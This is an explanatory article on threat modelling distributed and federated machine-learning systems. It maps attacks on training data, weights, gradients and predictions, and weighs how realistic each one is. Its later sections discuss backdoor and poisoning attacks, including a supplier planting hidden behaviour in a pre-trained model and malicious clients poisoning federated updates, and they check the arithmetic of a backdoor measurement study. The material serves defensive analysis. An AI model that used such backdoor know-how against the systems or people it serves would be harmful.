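# Threat modelling a distributed learning system: attacks on training data, model weights, gradients and predictions

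## Distributed learning, its four assets and the three security properties

A distributed learning system trains a machine-learning model, or uses one to answer requests, across machines that are not all owned or controlled by the same party. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the function's outputs are close to the correct answers on a set of examples, called the training data.

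People spread this work over many machines for two main reasons. The first is that the model may be too big, or the training too slow, for one machine. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cite the Llama 3 405B language model, which was trained on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs). The second is that the data may be held by people and organisations that will not share it, such as phone owners or a group of hospitals, so the training has to happen where the data is. One company may own every machine, several customers may rent parts of the same cluster, or strangers may pool their hardware. Avraham and colleagues took the last approach, training a model with 8.6 billion weights over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them consumer GPUs on ordinary internet connections.

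A threat model for a distributed learning system is a written account of what is worth protecting in it, who could attack it, and how. One workable way to build one is to take four assets (training data, model weights, gradients and predictions) and ask how an attacker could break the confidentiality, integrity or availability of each. An analyst needs to know where the four assets come from before answering these twelve questions.

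### One training step in a cluster

In data-parallel training, every worker (usually one GPU) holds a full copy of the weights and a different share of the examples. Each worker runs its examples through the model, measures the error, and computes a gradient. This is a list with one number per weight, and each number is the rate at which the error would rise if that weight grew. The workers average their lists, and each then moves its own copy of the weights a little way against the average. In the simplest form, with $N$ workers, gradients $g_k$ and a small step size $\eta$, the rule is

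$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} g_k$$

All the workers start from the same weights and apply the same change, so their copies of the model stay identical. Workers have to synchronise their gradients at every iteration, as *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) explains, because their copies would otherwise drift apart.

The gradient has one entry for each model weight, so it is large. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model with about 128 million weights on eight GPUs. Each GPU processes 65,536 tokens (words or fragments of words) in two batches, adds up the gradients from both, and then joins one exchange of roughly 256 MB, at two bytes per weight. The exchange is an all-reduce, an operation that takes a list from every worker and returns the combined list to all of them,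 so no central machine has to hold it. The volume grows with the model, and *The Big Send-off* (Singh, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of 4 GB per iteration for a billion weights at four bytes each.

A training step cannot finish until every worker has delivered its gradients, so one slow or failed machine holds up the rest. The Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. The full exchange is impractical on home connections, where Avraham and colleagues estimate that each one would take tens of minutes. In their system, contributors' machines therefore apply their own gradients locally and average a small part of their weights in the background.

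### One federated round

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, named federated learning and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging. In each round, a central server sends the current model weights to a random subset of clients, which may be phones or whole organisations. Each client trains on its own examples, often for several passes, and sends back only the updated weights, so the raw examples never leave the client. The server averages the results, counting each client in proportion to its number of examples, and starts the next round from that average.

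It is convenient to write what a client sends as an update $\Delta_k$, the weights it ended with minus the weights it received. If client $k$ has $n_k$ examples and the clients in the round have $n$ between them, then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 0.50, and two clients each train their own copy. Client A has 300 examples and moves the weight to 0.70, an update of +0.20. Client B has 100 examples and moves it to 0.40, an update of −0.10. The updates are averaged in proportion to the number of examples, so A counts for three quarters and B for one quarter. The average update is 0.75 × 0.20 − 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.125, and the new weight is 0.625.

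If every client takes one step over all its local data, this formula reduces to averaging gradients, much as the cluster does. McMahan and colleagues let clients take many steps because communication was the bottleneck. They assumed uploads of 1 MB per second or less, and the extra local work cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. The difference rarely matters for threat modelling, so "gradient" can stand for both quantities.

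### What the federated server needs

In the two-client example, the clients can instead weight their own updates. A multiplies its update by its number of examples, 300, and sends the result, 60, along with that count. B does the same and sends −10 and 100. The server adds the weighted updates to get 50 and the counts to get 400, then divides to get 0.125 again. It needs only the sum of the weighted updates, not the individual values 60 and −10.

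*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) uses this observation to build secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the sum of the clients' updates to the server. Suppose A and B privately agree on a random number, say 1,000, which A adds to its contribution and B subtracts from its own. The server receives 1,060 and −1,010, which still sum to 50. In the real protocol, every pair of clients shares such a mask for every entry of the update, and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, so a masked value on its own looks like random noise.

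A sum over two clients hides little, since A could subtract its own 60 from the 50 to recover B's contribution. Real groups are larger. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's system, gives a practical limit of hundreds of users per group, because the server's computation grows with the square of the group's size. The system then adds the group sums together in the ordinary way. Of the nine industrial platforms listed in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), five lack the protocol, although three of those five offer other cryptographic tools.

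### A request to the finished model

When training ends, the operator copies the weights to one or more prediction servers. A user sends an input, such as a photograph. The server runs it through the model without changing the weights and returns a prediction, which might be the label "cat" with a probability of 0.93, a ranked list of products, or a paragraph of text. With a large model, the operator may also split this computation over several machines. Intermediate values then cross a network, as *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes, but the user sees only the prediction.

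### The four assets

| Asset | Where it lives | How long it exists | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Cluster storage, or each client's own device | Months or years, often longer than the model | The worker or client that computes on it |
| Model weights | Memory of the workers, saved checkpoints, prediction servers, and every client in a federated round | A new version at each step or round; the final version for as long as the service runs | Whoever trains the model or runs it, but not the people who query it |
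| Gradients | Worker or client memory, the network, the server's memory | From their computation to the next change of the weights | The operation that combines them, which needs only the total |
| Predictions | The prediction server, the network, the user's device, sometimes a log | Moments, unless someone logs them | The user who asked, and sometimes the operator for monitoring |

*Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) lists ten primary assets. Six of them fit into the four-row list: data and labels count as training data, gradients and model updates as gradients, and global parameters and deployed models as weights. The other four are aggregation rules, client identities, communication metadata and audit logs. They have no rows of their own because an attacker usually wants them as a way to reach something else. This simplification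 can fail where taking part is itself sensitive, as in a federated study of HIV patients, and client identities then deserve their own row. The ten assets don't include predictions, although the survey discusses attacks on them.

### The three properties, by role

Almost everyone in a distributed learning system has legitimate access to something. Confidentiality, integrity and availability are therefore better defined by role than by the division textbooks tend to assume, between insiders who may touch the asset and outsiders who may not. An asset keeps its confidentiality if no party reads more of it than their role requires, its integrity if no party changes more of it than their role requires, and its availability if no party withholds more of it than their role allows.

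The federated server's role requires only the sum of the updates. If it inspects B's individual update, it breaches confidentiality, even though B sent the update willingly and the server followed every step of the protocol. Security researchers call such a party honest-but-curious.

Client B can violate integrity by changing the model more than its role permits, without breaking into any system. B should influence the average only in proportion to its 100 examples, but in plain federated averaging the server accepts the reported count without checking it. If B claims 1,200 examples, the average update becomes (60 − 120) / 1,500 = −0.04, and the model's weight falls to 0.46 instead of rising to 0.625.

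Of the three security properties, availability depends most on a machine's role in the system. A phone may drop out of a round when its battery runs low, and Bonawitz and colleagues designed their protocol to survive the loss of up to a third of the clients. A worker in a synchronous cluster cannot drop out without stopping all the others.

The standard reference, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses the three properties a little differently. This taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sorts attacks by what the attacker wants from the system as a whole, and it uses "privacy" where older security texts use "confidentiality". It classes corrupting training examples until the model is useless as an availability attack, since users lose a reliable service. Sorting by asset separates the change to the training data from the loss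 of good predictions. This is more fiddly, but it shows the analyst where a defence could go.

### The grid

Four assets and three properties make a grid of twelve cells. Here is one example for each.

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | An outsider works out from the model's answers that one patient's record was in the training set | A contributor slips mislabelled pictures into a shared dataset | An intruder encrypts the storage that holds the dataset |
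| **Model weights** | A customer builds a copy of the model by querying it | A supplier plants hidden behaviour in a pre-trained model | An intruder deletes the checkpoints of a half-finished run |
| **Gradients** | A server reconstructs a client's photograph from its update | A client sends an invented update that drags the average its way | One worker holds back its gradient and all the others wait |
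| **Predictions** | One user reads the answers meant for another | Stickers on a stop sign make a car's vision model see a speed limit | A user floods the service with inputs chosen to be slow to process |

Some of these attacks are not specific to machine learning. Encrypting storage and deleting checkpoints are ordinary break-ins, and Vassilev and colleagues expressly leave attacks on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. An analyst who works only from a catalogue of machine-learning attacks will therefore find some cells hard to fill. To turn the one-line examples into a threat model, the analyst still needs to identify, for each cell, a particular attacker with a realistic way across a trust boundary (a line where data or control passes between parties that do not fully trust each other).

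### Why gradients have their own row

This threat model treats gradients as a separate asset, even though workers compute them from the training data and the system then uses them to update the weights.

One reason is that gradients exist only briefly. A dataset or a checkpoint is a file, usually protected by access lists and disk encryption, but a gradient may never be written to a file. McMahan and colleagues point out that there is no reason to keep an update after the server has applied it, and that updates can and should be short-lived. Gradients are exposed in memory and as they cross the network, so an analyst who reviews only stored files will miss this exposure.

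Workers also transfer gradients far more than anything else in training. In the eight-GPU example, they exchange 256 MB at each update, after every 524,288 tokens. At the usual rule of thumb of four characters per token, those tokens are about 2 MB of text, so the gradient is over a hundred times the size of the text it was computed from. When a model is split into stages across several machines, the machines also send activations, the intermediate values that one stage passes to the next. Activations are also short-lived and derived from the data, so an analyst can put them in the same row as gradients.

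A gradient can reveal the data used to compute it. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard. Such a model commonly has at least one weight for each word in its vocabulary, and the gradient for that weight is non-zero only if the word occurred in the user's text. Anyone who can read the gradient can therefore use its non-zero entries to identify words the user recently typed. This is close to the worst case. McMahan and colleagues note that an update can never hold more information than the raw data and generally holds much less. They also note that a sum of many gradients from a dense model, in which most weights respond to every example, is harder to attack, but they concede that attacks remain possible.

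Dropping the row would also cause a practical problem. Vassilev and colleagues limit their treatment of privacy to attacks on deployed models, and they class malicious federated updates as control over the model. Both choices make sense for a taxonomy, but a threat model copied from it would have no obvious place for a server that quietly reads its clients' updates during training.

### Three systems to try it on

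In a federated recommender, phones train a shared model on what their owners watched, bought or skipped, and a company's server combines the updates. The company cannot vet millions of phones, and the owners have to trust a server they cannot inspect.

A multi-tenant training cluster is a pool of machines and network links that one provider rents to several customers at once, each training its own model. A customer's data, weights and gradients are all on the provider's equipment, alongside the jobs of other customers it does not know.

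A public image API lets anyone who registers send a picture to a trained model and get back labels with confidence scores. Users have direct access only to their inputs and the model's predictions, but with enough queries they may learn a good deal about the weights and the training data.

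## Drawing the system and marking its trust boundaries

The analyst draws the system, usually as a data-flow diagram, to find where an attacker could get in. *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Jaal and Bahsi, 2025) describes the diagram's four kinds of element. Entities are outside parties, such as users or another company's service. Processes are pieces of software that work on data. Data stores hold data, and data flows carry it from one element to another. The paper's example diagram, of a system that monitors patients at home, has two entities, ten processes, two data stores and 25 flows.

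The analyst then adds the trust boundaries. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Draw every entity, process, store and flow, from the place where the data originates to the person who uses the prediction.
2. Mark where each copy of the training data, weights, gradients and predictions sits, including caches, checkpoints, logs and backups.
3. Draw a line wherever the controlling party changes. The party in control of a machine is whoever can log in as its administrator, replace its software or switch it off.
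4. For every flow that crosses a line, record who can read it, who can change it and who can interrupt it.

Step 2 is easy to do carelessly because many copies exist only for operational reasons. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes how three US nuclear-weapons laboratories train language models together through one central server. A copy of a model with 70 billion weights takes about 130 GB, and handling several copies at once strained the shared machines. One remedy was to stream models as files. Long runs also need to save their state so that they can resume after a failure. Either practice can leave an asset on disk that the analyst had drawn only in memory.

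The "party" in step 3 may be a team. Jaal and Bahsi assumed that one organisation ran the whole machine-learning side of their system, but they still drew a boundary between data preparation and training, because different teams might handle the two and labelled data is an obvious target for poisoning. They drew no boundary between training the model and tuning it, because they judged that internal procedures could protect the flow between them.

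This choice matters because analysts commonly skip whatever stays inside a boundary. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a study of a healthcare system built on a language model, divides the system into eight zones, with separate ones for model management and data logging, and treats flows within a zone as secure. If an analyst forgets a boundary, the threats it would have exposed are therefore left off the list, and nothing shows that they are missing. When Jaal and Bahsi showed their results to four experts, two asked about insiders. If in doubt, it is safer to draw the boundary, since an unnecessary one adds only a few rows to the list.

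### Three hospitals and one server

Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to train a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. A university runs the server, a software company supplies the training program, and a commercial service stores the university's backups, which are not encrypted. The network connections are encrypted, and each end verifies the other's identity.

Inside each hospital, X-rays go from an image archive to a labelled extract and then to the training process, which produces an update. After training, each hospital runs its own copy of the model for its own doctors. The drawing has six closed lines, one around each hospital and one each around the university, the software company and the backup service. A network operator's cables run between them. These are the crossings for hospital A:

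| Flow | What it carries | Who can read it | Who can change it | Who can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update, A to server | Gradients | A, university | A, university | A, university, network operator |
| New weights, server to all hospitals | Weights | University, all three hospitals | University | University, network operator |
| Accuracy on A's own test images, A to server | A summary of predictions | A, university | A, university | A, university, network operator |
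| Training program, company to A | Code that will handle A's X-rays, weights and updates | Not secret | Software company | Software company, network operator |
| Saved state, server to backup service | Weights, and any updates saved with them | University, backup service | University, backup service | University, backup service, network operator |

The analyst compares what each named party can do with what its role requires. The university can read A's update although it needs only the sum, which is a threat to the confidentiality of gradients. Hospital A can send any numbers it likes, which is a threat to their integrity. Encryption has removed the network operator from two of the columns, but the operator can still cut the connection.

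The row for the training program is easy to leave out because the flow carries none of the four assets, but it does carry control. Once the program runs inside hospital A, it can access the X-rays themselves, and the company's influence reaches further than the university's. According to Kotevska and colleagues, two common ways of vetting such code scale poorly. If every site reviews the code, the sites duplicate work and reach uneven results, while a single central reviewer becomes a bottleneck that everyone has to trust. The researchers prefer a scheme in which publishers and reviewers sign each program and each site decides whose signatures to accept.

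An arrow on the diagram shows which way data moves. The analyst should note separately who opens the connection. In the three-laboratory system, the clients open encrypted tunnels to the server. A hospital that does the same does not have to accept connections from outside, but it still receives new weights through the tunnel.

Anyone who can read a flow can also compute values it doesn't carry. Suppose the three hospitals have equal numbers of images, one weight rises by 0.10 in a round, and A's own update to it was +0.16. A can work out that B's and C's updates averaged (3 × 0.10 − 0.16) / 2 = 0.07. If B shares its update with A, they can calculate C's exactly, even though neither can read the flow from C to the server. *Efficient Full-Stack Private Federated Deep Learning with Post-Quantum Security* (2025) accordingly distinguishes between attackers who target the clients' gradients, those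 who target the intermediate model, and those who wait for the deployed model.

A different design can move the boundary. In *FuSeFL* (2025), a model owner coordinates the training but cannot access the clients' data or the model's intermediate states, while separate aggregation servers combine values they cannot read. On the hospital diagram, the university's box would split into two, with a trust boundary between them. This helps only if different parties control the two boxes. *FuSeFL* leaves timing and traffic analysis out of scope, so the diagram would still show an operator who can learn some information from the size and timing of messages.

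### How the coordination pattern moves the boundaries

If the hospitals dropped the university's server and combined their updates by all-reduce, the university would disappear from the first row. In a common version, the hospitals form a ring and each splits its update into one part per participant, here three. A sends one part to B, which adds its own numbers for the same weights and passes the total to C, which adds its own. The hospitals sum the other two parts the same way, starting at B and C, then pass the finished totals around the ring until everyone has all three.

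B therefore sees a third of A's update exactly as A computed it. B can also falsify A's contribution before passing the total on, whereas with a central server it could falsify only its own. The same exchange may not cross a trust boundary if it happens inside one company's cluster. Dang and colleagues point out that a parameter server (a central machine that collects the workers' updates) concentrates trust in one place, but that all-reduce still needs authenticated membership, secure transport and some tolerance of faulty participants.

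With synchronous training, the server waits for every hospital's update, so any one hospital can delay the round, as a slow worker does in a cluster. With fully asynchronous training, the server applies each update on arrival, so anyone who downloads two consecutive versions of the weights can subtract one from the other to get a single hospital's update, multiplied by a step size. Secure aggregation hides an update only by summing it with others, so the server would have to collect several updates before applying them.

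Dang and colleagues list other drawbacks of asynchronous training, including stale updates, possible replay of old updates, and anomalies that are harder to trace to their source. There is still pressure to adopt it, because Kotevska and colleagues found that synchronous communication was the main source of failures and wasted time at scale. An engineer who switches to asynchronous training for speed may not notice that the switch adds readers to the gradient row.

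The drawing also depends on the number of participants. The analyst can draw three hospitals individually, but a million phones must be drawn as one box. The diagram then needs to show the process that admits new phones, because one attacker may register thousands of them. Dang and colleagues also describe gateways that combine updates from several devices before sending them to the server, and each gateway is another place where an attacker could read or change updates.

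*FuSeFL* assumes that its clients follow the protocol, partly because privacy laws and formal agreements bind them. That is reasonable for a hospital with a contract and a reputation. The paper also lists mobile devices as possible clients, and I think the assumption is much weaker for them.

### What the existing methods ask of the analyst

Most published methods build on STRIDE, which *Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls* dates to Microsoft in 1999. STRIDE stands for six threats, each of which violates the property in brackets: spoofing (authenticity), tampering (integrity), repudiation (being able to prove who did what), information disclosure (confidentiality), denial of service (availability) and elevation of privilege (authorisation).

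Tampering, disclosure and denial of service correspond to the change, read and interrupt columns of the hospital table. Spoofing and elevation of privilege are mostly ways to gain one of these abilities, as when an outsider poses as hospital A to send updates. Repudiation has no column, and an analyst should add one if the hospitals may later need to prove who sent a bad update.

Three later methods adapt this approach to machine learning. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) combines it with failure mode and effects analysis, a technique from safety engineering, to form STRIDE-AI. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents a software tool, ThreatFinderAI. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) is Microsoft's own guidance.

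| Method | What the analyst does | What the analyst gets |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Draws a data-flow diagram and checks the six threats against each element, or only against flows that cross a boundary | A list of threats, each tied to a place on the diagram |
| STRIDE-AI | Lists what each asset should do, what it depends on and how it could fail, then matches the failures to STRIDE threats | A table of assets, properties, threats and known attacks |
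| ThreatFinderAI | Draws the system with ready-made symbols and selects from threats that the software looks up | Chosen threats and countermeasures, with an optional simulation of financial losses |
| Microsoft's guidance | Assumes that the training data and its provider are compromised, and works through review questions | Answers for a security review, and a catalogue of attacks with mitigations |

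STRIDE fits the four-step procedure most closely. Jaal and Bahsi used STRIDE to find 18 threats to the machine-learning parts of their system, and ten of the threats were conventional, such as eavesdropping.

STRIDE-AI is slower, but its questions about failure bring out details that a diagram may not show. Mauri and Damiani applied it to a system that predicts equipment failures at solar-power sites. Cards at the sites sign the sensor readings, so an attacker cannot easily insert false ones. The company adds the labels later, on its own platform, so the signatures don't stop someone from flipping the labels. The method's main gap for a distributed system is that its asset tables have no entry for gradients.

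Von der Assen and colleagues tested their tool with seven people without security training, using a healthcare platform in which four experts had already found 44 threats. The experts judged that four of the seven, including a pharmacist, had found every relevant threat. The tool's database of 96 threats included all 44 from the experts, so participants had to recognise threats more than discover them. Users also still have to discard irrelevant suggestions. Von der Assen and colleagues leave tailoring the tool to federated learning for future work.

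Microsoft's assumption amounts to drawing a trust boundary at every data source, however reputable. Marshall and colleagues describe a company that collects oil-futures data from a well-known, trusted website. An intruder breaks into the site and changes the figures, but nothing in the company's own system looks wrong. Marshall and colleagues ask, among other things, whether the team could trace a bad record to the moment it entered the dataset, and whether it could return to an earlier version of the model. To answer either question, the hospitals would need to know which stores keep old versions.

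### Shostack's criticism

Microsoft's *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* describes an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray so that a model classifies a normal scan as abnormal, and states that this needs no special privileges. Adam Shostack, who wrote a standard textbook on threat modelling, reviewed the document in Shostack + Friends' *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020). He sketched the system and disagreed, because an attacker can alter a copy of the image but needs write access to the clinical image store to put the altered copy back. He argued that a diagram showing the system and the attacker's location would have made this clear.

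The same alteration may therefore be trivial in one system and require a break-in in another. Anyone who uses a public image API can submit an altered picture, because users are meant to send pictures. In the hospital example, the attacker would first have to reach the archive or the flow out of it. The analyst has to place the attacker on the diagram before judging how hard a catalogued attack such as "evasion" would be.

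Shostack was also puzzled by Microsoft's advice to change how one views trust boundaries, since it seemed to come down to tracking where the training data comes from. He thought the question "are you training from user-supplied inputs?" could become whether the diagram includes the training data. Microsoft did, though, intend its guidance to supplement its ordinary threat-modelling practice. Shostack conceded that a STRIDE analysis would not normally reveal attacks like the altered X-ray unless the analysts had special training. A diagram shows which parts of the system an attacker can reach, but analysts also need a catalogue of the attacks that are possible from there.

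### Common mistakes

The most common shortcut is to draw the model as a single box. Jaal and Bahsi criticise an earlier study that drew it as a single external entity. Under STRIDE, only spoofing and repudiation apply to external entities, so the study missed theft of the model and tampering with it. Jaal and Bahsi instead drew the store of model versions as a data store, separate from the processes that train and tune the model. The single-box mistake is visible on a four-by-three grid when stealing the weights, altering them and deleting a checkpoint all have the same entry point.

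A diagram is missing the retraining loop if the operator regularly trains new versions but no arrow leads out of the predictions. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats continuous training and monitoring as standard parts of running a model. If doctors' corrections to the model's answers go into next month's training set, then anyone who can enter a correction can write to the training data. The analyst should draw that flow even if it runs only once a month.

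Diagrams often show pre-trained models as files with no origin. Von der Assen and colleagues advise drawing the data collection even when another company carried it out, because it is part of the attack surface. A data store with no incoming arrow is a reliable sign of this omission, and checking for one also helps find forgotten labelling firms and purchased datasets.

Some errors are visible only in the table. An empty interrupt column usually means that someone assumed encryption was enough. If the table lists only an asset's intended readers, the analyst has probably copied the access policy and left out the administrators, backup services and suppliers that actually have access. The analyst can find them by asking who could restore the system after a failure.

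## Choosing one realistic attack for each cell

A marked-up diagram suggests many more than twelve attacks, and some seem to fit several cells. The analyst needs a rule for assigning each attack to a cell, and then tests for choosing the most realistic attack in each cell.

### The filing rule

An attack belongs to the cell where a party first reads, changes or withholds more of an asset than its role requires. The analyst records the entry point and the final harm separately, because either may involve a different asset.

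Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data. If a hospital offers a diagnostic model online, an insurer could use it to try to find out whether a customer's scan was among the training images. The insurer submits the scan and looks at the model's confidence, which tends to be higher for images from the training set. Any user may submit a picture and read the answer, so the insurer exceeds its role only when it learns something about the training set. The attack therefore goes under the confidentiality of training data. The entry point is the prediction service, and the final harm is that the insurer knows the customer was a patient at the hospital.

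Gradient inversion, the reconstruction of training examples from a gradient, usually goes in a different cell, the confidentiality of gradients. In the three-hospital system, it belongs there because the university exceeds its role as soon as it inspects hospital A's own update. The reconstructed X-ray is the final harm. But if secure aggregation hides the individual updates and the university reconstructs an X-ray from their sum, it has read no more of the gradients than its role requires, so the attack belongs under the confidentiality of training data. The distinction is useful because secure aggregation prevents the university from reading A's update but not from reconstructing examples from the sum.

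Some attackers poison a model to make it useless. If a contributor adds mislabelled X-rays until the model's accuracy collapses, the first breach is the change to the examples, so the attack goes under the integrity of training data. If a hospital sends corrupted updates instead, the attack goes under the integrity of gradients. In both cases the final harm is that doctors lose a working model.

Both attacks count as availability violations in the NIST taxonomy, which classifies attacks by the attacker's objective. Vassilev and colleagues also list model poisoning under integrity and under supply-chain attacks, with a different identifier each time. Clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker can alter examples but not choose their labels, has the same identifier under both availability and integrity.

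Sorting attacks by objective works well for describing a known attack to other people, but it is awkward for an analyst working from a diagram, which shows that a contributor can change the training data but not what that contributor wants. However, the taxonomy also links each attack to the capabilities it needs, such as control of training data, control of source code, or the ability to query the model. An analyst can therefore look up the capability that a crossing provides and find the attacks it makes possible.

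The filing rule puts attacks with very different consequences in the same cell. For example, ruining a model with bad labels and using a few altered images to plant a backdoor (behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses) both violate the integrity of training data. The analyst has to choose one for the grid and should keep the other as a runner-up.

### The tests of realism

Six questions help to decide between the candidates:

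1. Does the attacker's place on the diagram provide the access that the attack needs?
2. Does the attacker know enough about the model, the data and the defences?
3. What share of the clients or training examples must the attacker control, and for how long?
4. What would the attack cost in money, computing, skilled work and risk of punishment?
5. What would this attacker gain from it?
6. Could the same attacker get the same result more cheaply?

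The last question often eliminates the most sophisticated candidate. In the hospital system, the software company has no reason to use gradient inversion to reconstruct X-rays, since its program already runs where the X-rays are. The university has no login at any hospital, so gradient inversion may be its easiest route. Whether an attack is realistic therefore depends on which party would carry it out. If an ordinary break-in belongs in the same cell and is easier, it should fill the cell.

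The seventh test, the strength of the evidence, needs a scale of its own.

### What outsiders can reach

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) treats access and knowledge as separate capabilities and lists eleven kinds of access. Some of these differ in small but important ways. For example, a user who receives a probability for every label learns more from each query than one who receives only the winning label. An attacker may also have knowledge without access. If a company uses a well-known public model, anyone can study a copy without access to the company's servers.

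Research papers often assume generous access. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked with AI, and compared their answers with what published attacks require. These were the answers about access by third parties:

| What a third party might reach | Accessible | Not accessible |
|---|---|---|
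| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Model weights | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Submitting inputs to the model | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| The model's outputs | 49.1% | 37% |

The percentages are shares of all respondents, including those who skipped questions. Only 4.1% gave outsiders both the weights and the ability to submit inputs. An attacker needs both for white-box evasion (misleading a model using its weights). About 35% met the weaker requirements for evasion without the weights.

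The amount of access that papers assumed also differed from what companies reported. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data. Grosse and colleagues used the share of a company's data that came from public sources as a rough guide to how much an outsider could alter. They found that 10–30% was the least common range, as companies tended to take either none of their data from public sources or a great deal of it. The attacks in most model-stealing papers needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only about 12% of respondents had a limit in that range. Roughly 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about as many set no limit.

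An attack that fails the access test in one form may pass it in another. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) took models from third parties and trained them further on their own data. A supplier could plant a backdoor in such a model without access to the company's training data.

The survey dates from mid-2023 and covers only access that practitioners knew about and were willing to report. Its questions about third parties also don't fit participants in a federated system. Each client receives the weights in every round by design, so the 7.7% figure would be badly misleading there.

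### How many clients an attacker needs

In federated learning, whether an attack is realistic often depends on how many clients the attacker controls. Chen and colleagues, who published a measurement study of this in March 2026, argue that earlier research assumed attackers were too powerful. Attackers were given control of 20–50% of the clients in some papers, a guaranteed place in every round, and sometimes access to honest clients' updates before having to send their own. Chen and colleagues consider this last assumption impractical because an attacker who waits for the slowest honest client may miss the round's deadline.

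Their own experiments used 100 simulated clients, of which the server sampled 10 per round. Between 1% and 10% of the clients were malicious, and the server sampled them at random like the others. The server combined the updates by plain federated averaging, with no defence against poisoning. The researchers tried six backdoor attacks across six datasets of images, text and tables, but ran only four of the attacks on the text and tables.

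Assuming no defence is reasonable, judging by the researchers' own list of 14 federated learning platforms. All 14 support plain averaging. Eleven, including seven of the nine industrial platforms, have no listed protection against malicious updates. The other three are IBM's platform, Alibaba's platform and the academic platform Flower, and they offer robust aggregation, which limits the effect of a minority of bad updates. However, the list only describes what the software provides. An operator may have added its own defence, or may never have switched on the platform's.

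Chen and colleagues ran each attack in an "ideal" setting, where clients had similar data, equal computing power and reliable connections, and in a "practical" one, where all three varied. They measured average success over the last tenth of the training rounds, because a single reading at the end can catch a lucky peak. In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. In the practical setting, the results depended heavily on the attack and the data:

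- On hospital discharge records, one attack that targets unusual inputs kept working, while three others had much lower success at every share of malicious clients.
- On shopping records, an attack that splits its trigger among several clients did well at one particular share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, which an operator would probably notice.
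- On a standard set of small photographs, film reviews and news articles, several attacks remained highly successful.

Adding malicious clients did not reliably make the attacks stronger. Chen and colleagues conclude that idealised tests overstate the risk of poisoning, and the experiments support this for backdoors. They don't show how much of the difference comes from random participation, because the two settings, as the paper defines them, differ in how alike the clients are and not in how the server samples them. The paper also omits its results for attacks that aim to ruin accuracy and presents the backdoor results mainly as curves without exact figures.

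#### Checking the participation arithmetic

Chen and colleagues support their argument with two calculations. The first concerns an attack that needs at least four malicious clients in a round. If $K$ of the 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 10 different clients, the chance of getting exactly $m$ malicious ones is

$$P(M=m)=\frac{\binom{K}{m}\binom{100-K}{10-m}}{\binom{100}{10}}$$

They calculate that an attacker must compromise at least 71 clients to have a 99% chance that the server picks four or more of them in a round. This is correct if the server can pick the same client twice in one round. If it picks 10 different clients, as a real server would, 69 are enough, since the probability is 99.1% with 69 and 98.9% with 68.

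Either figure is far beyond most attackers, but the requirement of 99% in every round makes it so high. With 10 malicious clients, four or more take part in about 0.8% of rounds. The text and table experiments lasted 500 rounds, so this would happen about four times, and an attacker who needs four malicious clients in only one round can wait for it.

The second calculation concerns an attack that lasts for five consecutive rounds. Each client has a one-in-ten chance of selection, and Chen and colleagues put the chance of five selections in a row at $0.1^5$, or 0.001%, which they call almost impossible. That is the right figure for one particular client over five particular rounds. An attacker who controls 10 of the 100 clients needs only one of them to be present each time:

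$$P(\text{at least one})=1-\frac{\binom{90}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}}\approx 0.67, \qquad 0.67^5\approx 0.13$$

The chance is therefore about 13% for any given five rounds, and such a streak is practically certain to occur somewhere in 500 rounds. A single malicious client would take part in five consecutive rounds in fewer than one in 200 training runs of that length. The attacker with 10 clients still usually supplies only one or two of the 10 updates in a round, so taking part in every round doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds.

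The analyst should repeat these calculations with the numbers from the real system. If an attacker holds 10 phones out of a million and the server samples 100 per round, one of the attacker's phones takes part about once in a thousand rounds. In the hospital system, one compromised hospital is a third of the clients and takes part in every round. Chen and colleagues studied systems that train on large numbers of consumer devices, so their doubts that an attacker is guaranteed to take part don't apply to the three hospitals.

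### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, for evidence that criminals use the methods in research papers. They found no incident that involved such methods. The gradients in the title show which small change to an input would mislead a model most, and are different from the weight updates that clients exchange.

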